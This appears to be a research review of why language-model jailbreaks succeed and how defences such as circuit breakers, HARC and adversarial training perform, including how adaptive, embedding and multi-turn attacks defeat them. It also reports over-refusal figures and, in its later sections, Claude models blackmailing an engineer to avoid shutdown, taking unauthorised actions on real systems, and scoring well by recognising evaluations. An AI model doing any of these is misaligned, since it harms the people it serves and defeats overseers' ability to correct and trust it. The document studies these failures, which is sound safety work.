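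Interference is the sum of what other active features add to or subtract from a feature's reading. Suppose a model refuses when its reading for harm exceeds 0.5, and an unrelated feature, such as cooking, has a cosine of −0.3 with harm. A harmful request activates harm at 1 and cooking at 0, so the reading is 1 and the model refuses. If an attacker adds text that activates cooking at 2, the reading falls to 1 − 0.6 = 0.4 and the model complies. Twenty-five features with cosines of −0.04, each active at 0.6, would have the same effect. If training changed cooking's cosine with harm from −0.3 to −0.1, the attacker would need to activate cooking above 5, instead of above 1.67, to make the model comply.

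In this example, a probe along the harm direction would read 0.4, suggesting a recognition failure, but a decoder that accounted for both features could still recover the original value of 1. A linear probe may therefore fail to distinguish interference from failed recognition.

*Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition* (Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues, 2025) tested the idea in small networks whose features were known exactly. The attacks found by an optimiser had cosines of 0.92 to 0.97 with those predicted from the overlaps between features. When the network had one dimension for each class, none of 1,000 attempted attacks succeeded. Attacks also transferred between networks 98 per cent of the time when the training data forced the features into similar arrangements, and 5 per cent of the time when it did not.

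Stevinson and colleagues then trained image classifiers with a narrow layer before the output. When that layer represented ten classes in two dimensions, the overlaps between classes predicted an attack's side effects on the other classes with a correlation of 0.89. With ten dimensions, the correlation was 0.16. Some attacks still succeeded with ten dimensions, so crowding among the classes can't be the only weakness. Stevinson and colleagues say that superposition is sufficient for vulnerability but hasn't been shown to be necessary.

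Gorton and Lewis found that training toy models with 100 features and 20 dimensions on adversarial examples reduced superposition, and that models without this training had about twice as much interference. They couldn't measure superposition directly in ResNet18, a real image classifier, so they used a sparse autoencoder's reconstruction error as a proxy. This error was lower in the more robust versions, which they take as a sign of less superposition. But activations that vary along fewer dimensions are also easier to reconstruct, and Stevinson and colleagues found that such activations can make interference worse.

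Neither study tested jailbreaks. Superposition certainly occurs in language models, since Llama 3 8B has 4,096 dimensions for a vocabulary of over 128,000 tokens, but that doesn't show that attackers exploit it. Arditi and colleagues traced the effect of the nonsense string they studied to attention heads that shifted attention from the request to the string, even though such a string would be a natural candidate for exploiting superposition.

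Interference could also cause capability errors, for instance by raising the reading for "known answer" on an unfamiliar name. But such errors should be much rarer than successful attacks, because ordinary text activates few features at once. Superposition lets a network store more than its dimensions would otherwise allow, and Gorton and Lewis expect that a network would lose some of that capacity without it. If they are right, robustness training that removes superposition would tend to cause capability errors rather than fix them.

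### Stopping when the harm signal appears

The simplest way to test for disconnection is to leave the model unchanged and act on its harm signal from outside. In *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers*, Zou, Phan and colleagues (2024) trained a linear probe to recognise harmful replies from a model's activations, and replaced the reply with a refusal whenever the probe fired. Averaged over plain harmful requests and four kinds of attack, the success rate fell from 32.6 to 9.0 per cent in Llama-3-8B and from 80.6 to 19.0 per cent in Mistral-7B. Refusals in ordinary conversations rose from 2.2 to 6.2 per cent in Llama and from 2.0 to 3.6 per cent in Mistral.

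So in most of these attacks, the activations distinguished harmful replies from harmless ones while the model was writing, but the model kept writing. But the probe, like the directions Chua and colleagues took from replies, may have responded only to harmful text. The attackers also didn't know about the probe, and Zou and colleagues warn that probes are generally easy to defeat.

### HARC: raising both signals together

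Chua and colleagues designed HARC to build this connection into the model. It trains a small adapter using the harmfulness and refusal directions they had measured. Let p₁ be the cosine between the harmfulness direction and the activation at the end of the instruction, and p₂ the cosine between the refusal direction and the activation at the end of the prompt. The loss on a harmful prompt is

max(0, 0.5 − p₁) + max(0, 0.5 − p₂),

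and the loss on a harmless prompt is

max(0, p₁) + max(0, p₂).

Both cosines must therefore reach 0.5 on harmful prompts and stay at or below zero on harmless ones. A second pair of losses does the same for the first 32 tokens of the reply. Another term trains the model to refuse harmful requests. The last term preserves capability by penalising changes in the model's word probabilities on harmless conversations, measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence. It has ten times the weight of each of the others. Because training changes the activations, Chua and colleagues recompute the directions every 200 steps.

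The table gives the results before and after training. The harm score is the average over four attacks, and the other columns are percentages. XSTest and CoCoNot measure refusals of harmless requests.

| Model | Harm score | XSTest refusals | CoCoNot refusals | General ability | GSM8K |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.430 → 0.092 | 10.9 → 3.5 | 7.4 → 8.1 | 66.8 → 67.0 | 74.4 → 75.6 |
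| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.632 → 0.133 | 9.1 → 2.6 | 9.4 → 4.2 | 71.4 → 71.7 | 80.8 → 80.4 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 0.618 → 0.064 | 4.8 → 6.5 | 2.0 → 7.4 | 79.3 → 79.5 | 93.2 → 89.6 |
| Qwen-2.5-72B | 0.523 → 0.148 | 0.4 → 3.5 | 2.7 → 14.8 | 79.8 → 78.5 | 93.2 → 93.6 |

Chua and colleagues describe the results in the first two rows as 4.67-fold and 4.75-fold reductions in attack success. But the score is an average grade, rescaled from a five-point scale, so 0.092 doesn't mean that 9.2 per cent of attacks succeeded. The drop is still a large improvement, and in the smaller models it came with fewer refusals of harmless requests on XSTest.

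Over-refusal increased more in the larger models. Chua and colleagues describe over-refusal at this scale as close to the original level, but on CoCoNot it rose more than threefold in Llama and more than fivefold in Qwen.

### What HARC's success shows about the mechanism

Some of the improvement would have occurred without the harmfulness and refusal directions. Chua and colleagues added the parts of the loss one at a time and measured the harm score over three attacks:

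| Training | Llama harm score | Llama XSTest refusals | Qwen harm score | Qwen XSTest refusals |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| none | 0.492 | 10.9% | 0.631 | 9.1% |
| written refusals only | 0.180 | 23.9% | 0.312 | 33.9% |
| with the capability term | 0.233 | 6.5% | 0.400 | 9.6% |
| with prompt losses added | 0.120 | 3.9% | 0.147 | 5.7% |
| with reply losses added instead | 0.113 | 7.8% | 0.217 | 10.4% |
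| with both | 0.120 | 3.5% | 0.173 | 2.6% |

Written refusals and the capability term account for about 70 per cent of the total reduction in Llama and half of it in Qwen. Adding the losses on the two directions roughly halved the remaining harm. That is good evidence that these losses help, though a version with two random directions would show whether these particular directions matter.

HARC's losses also train the model to recognize harm, in addition to reconnecting recognition to refusal. If a prompt has a harmfulness signal of p₁ = 0.6 and a refusal signal of p₂ = 0.1, the loss is 0.4 and training raises the refusal signal. If an attack has hidden the harm, so that p₁ = −0.1 and p₂ = 0.6, the loss is 0.6 and training raises the harmfulness signal instead. The loss pushes both signals to be high on the same prompts, but no term makes one depend on the other.

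Results on individual attacks support this. The rewording attack had suppressed the harmfulness signal in Llama, so it was a recognition failure, yet HARC reduced its score from 0.470 to 0.060. Disconnection alone doesn't explain that reduction. Disguising requests as code had suppressed both signals, and HARC reduced that attack's score only from 0.350 to 0.290. Even after training, the model's activations on these requests resembled those on harmless ones. Chua and colleagues explain that HARC amplifies an existing signal and has almost nothing to amplify when both are missing.

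A cleaner test of whether refusal is disconnected from harmfulness would add the harmfulness direction to the model's activations on harmless prompts, before and after HARC training. If HARC tied refusal to harmfulness, adding the direction should cause more refusals after training than before. If HARC only raised the harmfulness and refusal signals on familiar kinds of harm, the effect of adding the direction might hardly change.

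An adaptive attacker, who knows the defence and designs attacks against it, could exploit the remaining gap by searching for inputs that keep both signals low. Chua and colleagues did not test such attackers, but they did test one who could retrain the model. Retraining on about 160 harmful examples was enough to undo HARC's protection. They attribute this to HARC changing only a small part of the activations, which also helps preserve the model's other abilities.

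### Circuit breakers

Zou and colleagues' own method, circuit breakers, does not depend on refusal. It tries to make the internal states that lead to harmful text unusable. If h is an activation in the original model and h′ is the corresponding activation in the trained one, the loss on harmful text is

max(0, cos(h, h′)),

which is zero once the new activation is perpendicular to the old one or points away from it. On harmless text the loss is ‖h − h′‖, which keeps the activations where they were. The training data includes harmful replies without the requests that produced them, so that the model learns to break off even after something has bypassed its refusals. It then usually refuses or produces incoherent text.

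In Zou and colleagues' tests, the average attack success rate fell from 38.1 to 3.8 per cent in Llama-3-8B and from 76.7 to 9.8 per cent in Mistral-7B. Llama's refusals of ordinary requests rose from 2.2 to 6.2 per cent, and its scores on a conversation test barely changed.

Later evaluations were much less favourable. Within weeks, *Revisiting the Robust Alignment of Circuit Breakers* (Schwinn, 2024) reported a 100 per cent attack success rate from optimising the numerical vectors that represent the input. Zou and colleagues had reported 9.6 per cent in Llama for an attack of this type. The attack requires access to the model's internals, so the result provides little evidence about attacks by ordinary users.

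Bullwinkel, Russinovich and colleagues (2025), in *A Representation Engineering Perspective on the Effectiveness of Multi-Turn Jailbreaks*, used only text, spreading each harmful request over a conversation. Of their automated attacks, 54.2 per cent succeeded against the Llama model with circuit breakers, only slightly less than against the ordinary model. The exact rate is uncertain because they found that the automatic grading didn't always match their definition of success.

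They then examined five successful attacks. A probe trained on single exchanges separated harmful replies from harmless ones with 99.9 per cent accuracy. When they gave the model the same final reply with more of the earlier conversation, the probe usually classified fewer of the reply's tokens as harmful. Because the reply didn't change, its wording can't explain the shift, although the probe may still have been tracking the style of the conversation. This favours the recognition explanation, in which the circuit breaker fails because the harmful text no longer produces the state it was trained to interrupt.

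Multi-turn attacks therefore differ from the persona and rewording attacks, where the harm signal returned during the reply. They also expose the assumption behind circuit breakers that harmful text produces similar internal states however the attacker obtained it. Zou and colleagues had evidence that this holds only in part. When they trained on one category of harm and tested on others, protection depended largely on how similar the categories were. Adding long conversations to the training data would still leave the next unfamiliar kind of attack uncovered.

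In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) reached a 100 per cent success rate against circuit breakers by adapting an automated attack to the defence. They tested 12 defences against jailbreaks and related attacks, and broke most of them over 90 per cent of the time, although the attack success rates originally reported were near zero. Chua and colleagues found that circuit breakers also transfer unevenly between models. Circuit breakers reduced the harm score from 0.430 to 0.120 in Llama-3.1-8B, but only from 0.632 to 0.509 in Qwen-2.5-7B, even after further tuning.

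### Training with the activations disturbed

Latent adversarial training prepares a model for attacks without specifying what they look like. *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs* (2024) adds a disturbance δ to the residual stream and solves

min over the weights of [max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of the loss],

where ε limits the size of the disturbance. An optimiser looks for the δ that does most to produce the unwanted reply, and training then adjusts the weights so that the model behaves well in spite of it. Of the methods compared here, this is the closest to what the interference explanation recommends, because it prepares the model for combinations of features that ordinary text would not produce. It would also help if the disturbance happened to imitate a disconnection.

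Yu, Hambardzumyan and colleagues (2024), in *Robust LLM safeguarding via refusal feature adversarial training*, replace the search with a single calculated disturbance. During part of the training on harmful requests, they remove the refusal direction, which they recompute every four steps, and still require the model to refuse. This builds in redundancy because the model has to learn other ways to refuse.

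Yu and colleagues compared the two methods in Llama-3-8B. The second column below averages the success rates of four text-based attacks, and the third gives the success rate when the experimenters removed the refusal direction. MT-Bench scores conversation out of ten, and XSTest here shows how often the model answers harmless requests.

| Training | Text attacks | Refusal direction removed | MT-Bench | MMLU | XSTest answers |
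| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| none | 16.6% | 53.3% | 7.24 | 65.9% | 97.2% |
| refusal examples only | 16.5% | 50.8% | 6.85 | 65.0% | 96.4% |
| latent adversarial | 9.0% | 45.0% | 6.54 | 63.8% | 98.0% |
| refusal-feature adversarial | 7.8% | 10.4% | 6.98 | 65.2% | 97.6% |

Refusal examples alone did nothing against the text attacks, so the disturbances must account for most of the benefit. Neither adversarial method increased over-refusal, but latent adversarial training lowered the MT-Bench score by 0.7 points and MMLU by 2.1. The latent adversarial training model was released by the method's developers and trained on different data, which may explain some of the difference. The 10.4 per cent result is less impressive because refusal-feature training had already trained the model on exactly that intervention.

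These 2024 results come from the developers of one of the two methods, who ran the attacks with default settings. Circuit breakers looked just as strong under similar conditions. Nasr and colleagues draw a lesson from image classifiers, where only training that optimises the disturbance inside the training loop has given meaningful robustness, and only against the kinds of attack used in training. Latent adversarial training meets that condition for disturbances to activations, but refusal-feature training, HARC and circuit breakers do not, because none of them searches for the worst-case disturbance.

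Yu and colleagues base their method on the claim that attacks work in the same way, by removing the refusal direction. In three models, successful attacks shifted activations away from that direction, and resetting the activations along it to their usual level for harmful requests stopped nearly all of the attacks. But adding a refusal direction also makes models refuse harmless requests, such as those for cake recipes, so the reset might stop an attack that had worked in some other way. Like Arditi and colleagues' direction, theirs also mixes harmfulness with refusal, so the experiment can't show whether a model failed to recognize the harm or recognized it without that leading to refusal.

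The failures that remained after training suggest that the model had trouble recognizing harmful requests. They often involved prompts that pushed it into another language or an unusual English dialect. Training a model to refuse by several routes doesn't help much if it doesn't recognize what it should refuse. Yu and colleagues had computed the refusal direction from ordinary instructions, and they recommend using a wider range of instructions.

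### Effects on hallucination and reasoning

If jailbreaks and capability errors had a common cause, training that removed one should also reduce the other. The clearest measurements come from circuit breakers, which cut attack success in Llama-3-8B tenfold while its TruthfulQA score stayed at 51.7 per cent and its GSM8K score went from 78.6 to 78.5. Mistral's scores rose from 66.8 to 67.0 on TruthfulQA and from 42.9 to 44.1 on GSM8K. HARC changed GSM8K scores by about a point in the two smaller models, or one to three of the 250 problems tested.

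These results are weaker evidence against a common cause than they seem. Circuit breakers penalise changes to the activations on harmless text, and HARC penalises changes to the word probabilities. These penalties discourage improvements as well as damage, so a model trained this way would be unlikely to get much better at arithmetic even if jailbreaks and arithmetic errors shared a mechanism. A fairer test would relax the penalty and measure whether accuracy rose or fell.

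One model did improve in both respects. Zou and colleagues combined circuit breakers with other methods of controlling activations in a version of Llama-3-8B called Cygnet. The average success rate of attacks fell to 0.8 per cent, while the model's scores rose from 51.7 to 60.0 on TruthfulQA and from 78.6 to 81.0 on GSM8K. Circuit breakers alone left both scores unchanged, so the gains probably came from the other methods.

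In another of their comparisons, a Mistral model with adversarial training scored 45.5 per cent on TruthfulQA, while the standard chat model scored 66.8 per cent. The two models had different training histories, so adversarial training may not be responsible for the lower score.

Robustness methods can also lower scores on reasoning tests. Chua and colleagues tested CAST, which steers a model towards refusal when a prompt appears harmful. In Llama-3.1-8B, CAST reduced the harm score only from 0.430 to 0.355, while the GSM8K score fell from 74.4 to 58.0 per cent and the score on a programming test fell from 62.2 to 50.0. It is unclear from these scores whether the model made more mistakes or declined to answer more often, and only more mistakes would suggest that the steering had disturbed its reasoning.

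A method called RepBend had nearly the opposite effect in Qwen-2.5-7B. The trained model refused every harmless request on both over-refusal tests, yet solved 79.6 per cent of the GSM8K problems, compared with 80.8 before. The GSM8K prompts included worked examples, which may have kept the model from responding as it usually does to users. The result is still further evidence that refusal and arithmetic can change separately, and a reason not to judge the side effects of robustness training by capability scores alone.

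TruthfulQA is an imperfect test of hallucination because it concentrates on popular misconceptions. Zou and colleagues, Chua and colleagues, and Yu and colleagues don't report how often their models invent facts about people or things that don't exist. A benefit would be most likely there, because harmful requests and unanswerable questions seem to share the part of the mechanism that stops an answer. Training that strengthened this part should make a model decline more often when asked about a fictional scientist, while training that only improved harm detection should not.

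There is even less evidence in the other direction. Mahmoud and colleagues weakened refusals by steering models towards truthfulness, while Jin and colleagues' remedies for hallucination made two image models harder to jailbreak. Most of these changes were made while the model was running, and none of the three robustness studies trained a model for factual accuracy and then attacked it. An experimenter could train two copies of a model on the same questions, one to admit when it doesn't know the answer and the other to answer correctly where it can. If admitting ignorance strengthened a shared stopping mechanism, the first copy should be better than the second at resisting attacks that leave the harm signal intact. The two copies should do about equally badly against attacks that hide the harm.

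## Whether safety improves as models become more capable

Robustness training would matter less if models became safer simply by becoming more capable. This idea combines three claims that each need separate evidence: more capable models score better on safety tests, capability is the reason, and better scores mean safer behaviour under attack. Scores could instead rise because the companies with the most capable models also do the most safety training. And a model that refuses every plainly harmful request may still comply with a disguised one.

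### What the mechanisms predict

To give harmful help, a model has to go ahead with the request and also be able to carry it out. Let u be the probability that it recognises the harm, q the probability that it refuses once it has recognised it, and a the probability that it can do what the user asks. If these are independent and the model refuses only what it recognises as harmful, it gives harmful help at a rate of

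a(1 − uq) = a(1 − u) + au(1 − q).

Recognition failures contribute a(1 − u), and response failures contribute au(1 − q).

Suppose a small model has u = 0.6, q = 0.8 and a = 0.5. It gives harmful help 26 per cent of the time, with 20 percentage points from recognition failures and 6 from response failures. A more capable model might have u = 0.95 and a = 0.9. If q is still 0.8, the rate is 21.6 per cent, with 4.5 percentage points from recognition failures and 17.1 from response failures. The total falls only slightly, and response failures nearly triple.

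Better understanding should therefore reduce failures like those in Zulu and Yoruba. It won't necessarily raise q, which depends on how developers trained the model to respond. Even recognition failures can become more common if the ability to carry out requests improves fast enough. This may explain why larger models gave more harmful answers when Chua and colleagues disguised requests as code.

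Something similar should hold for hallucination. A model that can answer more questions correctly has fewer occasions to invent facts, but it may be no better at declining to answer when it lacks the information.

### Which safety tests follow capability

Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, measured how closely safety tests track general capability. They ran 26 chat models on 12 capability tests, including MMLU and GSM8K, and rescaled the scores on each test to have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. Principal component analysis then gave the direction p along which the models differed most. The capability score of model i was

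cᵢ = Σⱼ Bᵢⱼpⱼ,

where Bᵢⱼ is its rescaled score on test j. This one number captured 70.8 per cent of the variation among the models. Llama-3 70B scored 4.58, for example, and a Qwen model with half a billion parameters scored −7.56.

They then computed the rank correlation between this score and each safety test, with every test scored so that higher means safer. For comparison, the capability tests correlated with one another at 0.675 on average.

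| Safety test | What a high score means | Correlation with capability |
| --- | --- | --- |
| ETHICS | recognises everyday moral considerations | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA | resists common misconceptions | 0.81 |
| MT-Bench | holds conversations that people would prefer | 0.79 |
| GCG | resists strings that an optimiser found | −0.28 |
| Human jailbreaks | resists jailbreaks that people wrote | −0.31 |
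| TAP | resists jailbreaks that another model wrote | −0.43 |
| Sycophancy | doesn't repeat the user's preferred answer | −0.67 |
| WMDP, biosecurity | lacks knowledge useful for biological weapons | −0.88 |

More capable models scored better on about half the safety tests, but not on the ones that involved jailbreaks. Ren and colleagues use "safetywashing" to mean presenting a gain in capability as progress in safety, which is easy to do with the tests near the top of the table.

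The results fit the difference between recognising a problem and acting on it. ETHICS tests whether a model can identify what is wrong, while the jailbreak and sycophancy tests measure how it behaves. Ren and colleagues suggest a similar distinction between moral knowledge and behaviour, but warn against relying on it without measuring each new test.

These figures also limit how closely accuracy and jailbreak resistance can have moved together. If two tests have rank correlations r₁ and r₂ with the same capability score, the correlation between the tests can't exceed

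r₁r₂ + √((1 − r₁²)(1 − r₂²)).

For TruthfulQA and the three jailbreak tests, the limits are 0.33, 0.30 and 0.18, so resisting misconceptions was at best weakly related to resisting jailbreaks across these models. If one mechanism were the main cause of both failures, the relation should have been stronger. But developers gave these models different amounts of safety training, which could have hidden a common mechanism.

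The negative correlations with jailbreak resistance are weak evidence that capability makes models easier to attack. Even if the 26 models were independent, only the −0.43 correlation would pass the usual test of significance, and models from the same family aren't independent. The safer conclusion is that capability gave no visible protection. The jailbreaks were transfer attacks, which nobody had adapted to the models tested, so a determined attacker would probably have done better against all of them. The models date from 2024 or earlier, and Ren and colleagues recommend repeating such measurements whenever training methods change.

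Ren and colleagues' method can't show that capability causes the higher scores. Training compute, which developers can choose more directly, correlated with TruthfulQA scores at 0.83 and with jailbreak resistance at −0.09 to −0.23, but developers who use more compute may also do other things differently. Changing safety while holding capability fixed is a better test. Anthropic's *Automated researchers can reliably mitigate alignment failures* (2026) describes such an experiment, in which Claude searched for training methods to reduce ten kinds of failure, including deception, sycophancy and jailbreaks. For all ten, Claude found methods that improved scores on the relevant public tests without reducing capability. Better safety scores therefore don't require a more capable model, though they may overstate how safely a model behaves outside the tests.

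### Being right and knowing when it is wrong

*Safetywashing* reports two correlations directly relevant to hallucination. The Brier score, the average squared gap between a model's probabilities and the outcomes, had a correlation of 0.955 with accuracy on MMLU. A model is well calibrated if, for example, it is right 70 per cent of the time when it gives a probability of 70 per cent. Calibration error alone had a correlation of only 0.20 with accuracy.

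The Brier score mixes the two. In a simple case where a model states the same confidence c in every answer and is right with probability p, the score is

(p − c)² + p(1 − p).

The term (p − c)² is calibration error, and p(1 − p) depends only on accuracy. A perfectly calibrated model scores 0.25 if it is right half the time with 50 per cent confidence, and 0.09 if it is right 90 per cent of the time with 90 per cent confidence.

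More capable models in this sample were right more often, but not much better at estimating how often they were right. Chat models were also worse calibrated than base models. This is discouraging for anyone who expects capability to stop models from making things up, because declining to answer when they don't know depends on their estimate of their own knowledge.

### Consistent and inconsistent errors

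Counting failures also leaves out whether a model fails the same way each time. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, ask whether more capable models will fail by consistently pursuing the wrong goal or by acting inconsistently. They gave models the same task at least 30 times and split the error:

error = bias² + variance.

Bias measures how far the model's average behaviour is from the target, and variance measures how much its attempts differ from that average. Error-incoherence is the share of the total error that comes from variance.

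For example, suppose a model should refuse a request, and a refusal scores 1 and compliance scores 0. If the model refuses 70 times in 100, its average score is 0.7. Bias² is (1 − 0.7)² = 0.09, variance is 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21, and error-incoherence is 0.21 / (0.09 + 0.21) = 0.7. If the model refuses only 10 times in 100, its error-incoherence is 0.1.

Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, two OpenAI reasoning models and the Qwen3 family on science questions, general knowledge, programming tasks and questions about AI risk. In every setting, errors became more incoherent as the models reasoned for longer or took more actions. Harder questions take longer, so the researchers also compared long and short attempts at the same question. The longer attempts were more incoherent but about as accurate.

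The effect of model size was less consistent. As Qwen3 models grew to 32 billion parameters, their errors on easy MMLU questions became more coherent. On the hardest questions, bias fell faster than variance and errors tended to become less coherent, but that trend was noisy. Hägele and colleagues also trained small transformers to imitate the steps an optimiser takes to minimise a simple mathematical function. As these transformers grew, bias fell much faster than variance, so they may have learned the objective sooner than they learned to pursue it reliably.

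They conclude that failures of advanced AI are more likely to resemble industrial accidents than the steady pursuit of a bad goal. Part of the result may come from how error-incoherence is calculated. For a single pass-or-fail outcome scored as in the refusal example, it equals the success rate. The researchers scored unit tests in the programming tasks this way, and across several tests error-incoherence is the average success rate, weighted by how often the model fails each test. A model that passes one test 80 per cent of the time and another 10 per cent has an error-incoherence of 0.23. Raising the 80 to 100 reduces it to 0.10, while raising the 10 to 50 increases it to 0.59. Errors can therefore look more coherent when a model improves on easy items and less coherent when it improves on hard ones, even if what it is trying to do hasn't changed. The multiple-choice results use a different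 formula, though other versions of the measure gave similar patterns. The comparison of long and short attempts is harder to explain this way, because accuracy hardly differed.

### Objections to treating misalignment as error

RobertM (2026), in *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, objects that the measure ignores the size of the error. A model with a tiny variance and an even tinier bias counts as highly incoherent although it almost always succeeds, while a broken model that gives the same answer to everything counts as coherent. In the comments, members of the research team accepted that the term "coherence" had caused confusion and that some of their writing had overstated what the results imply for superintelligence. They defended the experiments and argued, it seems rightly, that developers train models to reduce total error, not to change its split between bias and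 variance.

RobertM also objects that the paper assumes models don't deliberately hide their aims. The team replied that a model that did so would have a consistent bias. That is true if the tests catch the behaviour, but a model that behaved well in every test and badly afterwards would produce no test error to split into bias and variance.

The bigger difficulty is that bias covers both safety failures and capability errors. A model that always names Sydney as the capital of Australia has a consistent error but no bad goal, and a model that complies with one harmful request in ten has an inconsistent safety failure. *The Hot Mess paper conflates three distinct failure modes* makes a related criticism of variance, which it divides into failures with different causes and remedies. Neither bias nor variance identifies a mechanism, and Hägele and colleagues say they did not investigate one.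 They also chose tasks with well-defined targets, and expect consistent error to dominate where developers have trained a model towards the wrong objective.

*Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper* questions the comparison of long and short attempts. For many questions, a short argument may justify only one or two of the options, while a long one could justify more. If so, longer attempts would vary more because of the questions, regardless of which model answered them.

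Inconsistency is also little comfort where attackers are concerned. If a model refuses a request 99 per cent of the time and attempts are independent, someone who tries 100 times succeeds at least once with probability

1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.63.

Repetition can also help the defender. Hägele and colleagues averaged up to 32 of one model's answers to each science question, and variance fell in inverse proportion to the number of answers while bias stayed the same. They point out that averaging is impractical when a model acts in the world, because it often can't undo an action and try again.

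### Size, training and thinking time under attack

Before applying their own training, Chua and colleagues ran the same tests on small and large Llama and Qwen models. The larger models made fewer capability errors, scoring about 19 points higher on GSM8K in Llama and 12 points higher in Qwen. They also over-refused less. On XSTest, over-refusal was less than half as common in the larger Llama and almost absent in the larger Qwen.

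Harmful compliance did not change consistently with model size. The average harm score over four attacks was 44 per cent higher in the larger Llama than in the smaller one, but 17 per cent lower in the larger Qwen. The larger Qwen seems to have become better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones, since it handled both kinds better. The larger Llama may simply have refused fewer requests of both kinds.

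Safety training made far more difference than model size. The large model's harm score differed from the small model's by a factor of at most 1.4 in either direction, while HARC reduced the score by a factor of 3.5 to 9.7. These attacks didn't adapt to the defence, so the reduction might be smaller against attacks that do. In *H-Neurons*, amplifying the neurons increased compliance somewhat less in larger models, but that doesn't show that larger models resist attacks better overall.

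More thinking time has not given reliable protection either. In Mao and colleagues' tests of three Qwen3 models, larger models gave slightly fewer harmful answers with reasoning off, but with reasoning on, the largest model gave them as often as the smallest. Reasoning therefore increased harmful answers most in the largest model. While reasoning, these models often identify harm and then override that judgment. By contrast, Hägele and colleagues found that larger reasoning budgets improved accuracy on science questions. Extra reasoning can evidently reduce capability errors without reducing safety failures.

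### From Claude 4 to later models

A new generation of models can also be less safe than its developers expected. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic's assessment of Claude 4, its most capable model family at the time, found increased susceptibility to jailbreaks. The assessment also found what Anthropic calls agentic misalignment. When acting as an agent in fictional scenarios, the model sometimes did something unethical to protect itself or its goal, such as blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down.

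In one published example, a model wrote that its plan "could be considered blackmail" and then went ahead because the stakes were high. Judging by the written reasoning, this was closer to a response failure than a recognition failure. Kutasov and colleagues attribute the behaviour mainly to gaps in safety training, which had consisted almost entirely of ordinary chats without tools. They think that when training didn't cover a situation, the model fell back on what it had learned in pretraining about how AIs behave in stories. In one scenario, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more often when the AI had a name other than Claude.

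They then trained Claude Sonnet 4 in several ways and measured how often it misbehaved in three such scenarios:

| Additional training | Amount of text (tokens) | Misaligned behaviour |
| --- | --- | --- |
| none | – | 22% |
| resisting temptation in similar scenarios | 30 million | 15% |
| the same, with better ethical reasoning in the replies | about 30 million | 3% |
| more of the same | 85 million | about 1% |
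| advising users who face ethical dilemmas | 3 million | about 1% |

The advice data was much less like the test than the other data, because the user faced the dilemma and the model only had to discuss it. Yet it worked as well as 28 times as much text about scenarios similar to the test, and the resulting model also did best on a broader automated assessment. The quality of the replies mattered a great deal, and the rate was 19 per cent when the researchers left out a step in which Claude rewrote each reply to fit Anthropic's statement of its values.

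In another experiment, training on documents about those values and on stories of well-behaved AIs reduced blackmail from 65 to 19 per cent, even though the stories weren't about blackmail. Improvements of this kind also persisted through later reinforcement learning. These results are good evidence that safety training can carry over to unfamiliar situations. Because the researchers compared versions of the same model, greater capability can't explain the gains. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026), in *Model Spec Midtraining*, found that two models given the same safety training could adopt different values, depending on which documents about intended behaviour they had seen beforehand.

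Comparisons between released models are much harder to interpret, because capability and training change together. Claude Opus 4.5 scored zero on the agentic misalignment tests after Anthropic changed its safety training. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored close to zero, but it had trained on scenarios resembling the test. In situations very different from those scenarios, it misbehaved much more often than Opus 4.5 or the Claude 4.6 models.

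A low misalignment score can also mean that a model has recognised the test. According to *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Sonnet 4.5 recognised evaluations better than earlier models did. When researchers subtracted a direction for this awareness from its activations, its rate of misalignment on Anthropic's tests rose from zero to about 8 per cent. In this case, greater capability improved the score more than it improved behaviour.

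External safeguards also complicate comparisons. A filter that blocks harmful answers reduces the attack success rate without changing the model, so a new product can look safer when only the filter has improved. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) discusses incidents in which Claude models, running without their usual cybersecurity safeguards during tests, took unauthorised actions on real computer systems. Anthropic attributes the incidents to a failure of operational security and to two alignment problems, motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task, neither of which is a lack of ability.

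Comparing hallucination, harmful compliance and over-refusal across generations would require running old and new models on the same fresh prompts, with the same grader and with external safeguards switched off. Domingues and colleagues came close for open models by fine-tuning two generations of Gemma on the same bad data. Hallucination and dangerous content increased less in Gemma 4 31B than in Gemma 3 12B, but the newer model still became much more deceptive. Because the newer model was more than twice as large, the comparison can't separate the effect of size from that of training. It also measures how easily the models go wrong in fine-tuning, not how often they do so in ordinary use.

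### How far safety training carries over

Lindsey wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026) that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This is more pessimistic than *Teaching Claude Why*, and Lindsey wrote it after Anthropic had applied the methods described there to every production model from Opus 4.5 onwards.

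The two are compatible. Kutasov and colleagues also found that the most obvious method, training on situations like those in the test, improved the test score without reducing misalignment on separate audits. They describe their better methods as only part of a solution and have no systematic evidence on how well these methods work as models grow. Most of their experiments used Anthropic's smaller and mid-sized models. So training can carry over to new situations, but developers can't assume that it has, and they have more situations to check when a model is more capable.

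It may also become harder to check why a model gave a harmful answer. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and that OpenAI found the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra less useful for monitoring than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. When DeepSeek-R1 identified a danger and answered anyway, Mao and colleagues could see this in its text. If a more capable model does the same without writing it out, researchers will have to look for the harm signal in its activations to tell whether it failed to recognise the harm or recognised it and went ahead.
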